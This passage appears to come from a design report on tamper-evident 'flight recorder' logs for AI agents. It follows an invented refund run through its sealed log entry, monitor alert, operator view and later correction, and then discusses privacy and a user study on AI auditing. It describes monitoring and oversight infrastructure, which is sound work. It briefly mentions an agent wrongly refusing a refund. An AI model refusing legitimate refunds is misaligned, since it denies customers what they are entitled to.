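Aviation is therefore a precedent for sharing the source of the data while separating storage, retention and access. The comparison is limited because an aircraft's sensors are physical instruments, whereas the retailer controls the harness and has an interest in what it records. Investigators also know to look after an accident, but auditors may have no comparable signal when an agent wrongly refuses a refund.

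### One refund entry in full

The entry below describes the second payment attempt in R-0412. Its structure largely follows *Agent Flight Recorder*, which links eight kinds of information about an action: what the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what the software executed, the effects, the sources used, the software versions and the chain of delegation. The entry numbers and versions are invented.

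| Field in the sealed core | Value | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and entry | R-0412, entry 49 | Operator, auditor, engineer, customer |
| Time and phase | 10:05:23, written after execution | Operator, auditor, engineer |
| Action (encrypted) | `issue_refund`, €84 to customer C-118 for order 5512, attempt 2 | Operator, auditor, customer |
| Result | Paid, P-7730 | Operator, auditor, engineer, customer |
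| Software | Refund agent 3.2, with the versions of its model and harness | Auditor, engineer |
| Rule in force | Refund rule, version 7 | Auditor |
| Approval | Entry 47: Operator A, a person, at 10:04:50 | Operator, auditor |
| Grant | G-2204, which covers one payment of €84 for order 5512 | Auditor |
| Steps relied on | Entry 31 (photograph check) and entry 48 (attempt 1, no answer) | Auditor, engineer |
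| Delegation | Customer's request to the refund agent; no other agent involved | Auditor |
| Writer | The harness | Auditor |
| Payload references | Location and fingerprint of each payload | Auditor |
| Seal | Fingerprint of the previous entry in the log, and a signature | Auditor |

The approval has its own earlier entry. The harness encrypts the action with a key for this customer so that the retailer can erase the personal details later.

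The harness stores the payloads separately. For this entry, the payloads are the complete arguments, with the model's stated reason, and the payment service's full reply. An operator can open both while handling the case. The auditor receives the keys for the refunds selected for the audit, and an engineer repairing a fault gets a copy without the customer's details. Nobody on the refund team can administer the storage or change the access rules.

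*Agent Flight Recorder* excludes the model's raw reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. A company whose monitor relies on reasoning, as OpenAI's does, could store that reasoning as another payload with stricter access and a shorter retention period.

Any information that people or software receive later goes into new entries that refer to entry 49. In this version of the example, the payment service doesn't confirm the first payment until 11:30.

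| Time | Addition | Written by | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:07:00 | Severity: high; possible double payment under alert rule 12, version 2 | Monitor | Operator, auditor |
| 10:07:04 | Shown to Operator A: "€84 refund paid on second attempt, check for double payment" | Display software | Auditor |
| 10:08:10 | Alert closed; note: "Normal retry, one payment number" | Operator A | Operators, auditor |
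| 11:30:00 | Correction: attempt 1 also paid, as P-7729 | Reconciliation program | Operator, auditor, customer |
| 14:30:00 | Summary: "Customer received €84 twice; €84 to recover", with links to entries 48 and 49 and the correction | Summary model | Operator, auditor |

This arrangement gives engineers most of the freedom of a separate operational log. They can introduce a new severity scale and apply it to old runs by adding entries, without changing the sealed core. The auditor can still see the severity that applied at 10:07.

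### What the operator saw, and when

The entry for 10:07:04 is useful even though the alert is already in the log, because the alert may never have reached Operator A's screen. The display might have frozen, or R-0412 might have been at the bottom of a list of 60 alerts. An older version of the display might have left out the words "check for double payment". In each case, the auditor would have reason to examine the software before blaming the operator.

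The auditor can't reliably reconstruct the screen by opening the run in the current software. The display would now include the correction from 11:30, making it look as though Operator A had ignored an obvious double payment. To avoid this, the harness can log the exact text shown. For a view based on fixed rules, it can instead log the version of the display software and the last entry the software had read, which is enough to recompute the screen. Text from a language model has to be logged word for word.

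The storage is negligible. At 50 alerts a day and 1 KB for each, these entries would take up 9 MB over 180 days.

The operators' loss of privacy is more serious, because the times they open and close alerts reveal how fast they work and when they take breaks. The retailer should therefore log what it shows for alerts, approvals and summaries, but not every movement on the screen.

### Studies with users

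A brief search found no user study that compares a shared log with separate logs for auditors and operators. The closest match was *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which tested a tool that helps people find faults in AI systems. In its main study, 71 auditors, most with no experience of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, examined a shopping agent with and without help from AI. Four industry practitioners then evaluated the tool and a separate dashboard of the auditors' reports.

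The arrangement resembles one body of evidence with a different display for each group. But the study compared auditing with and without AI assistance and didn't vary how the groups shared their records. It also involved people deliberately testing an agent, not operators responding to alerts during a shift or auditors checking a company's claim months later.
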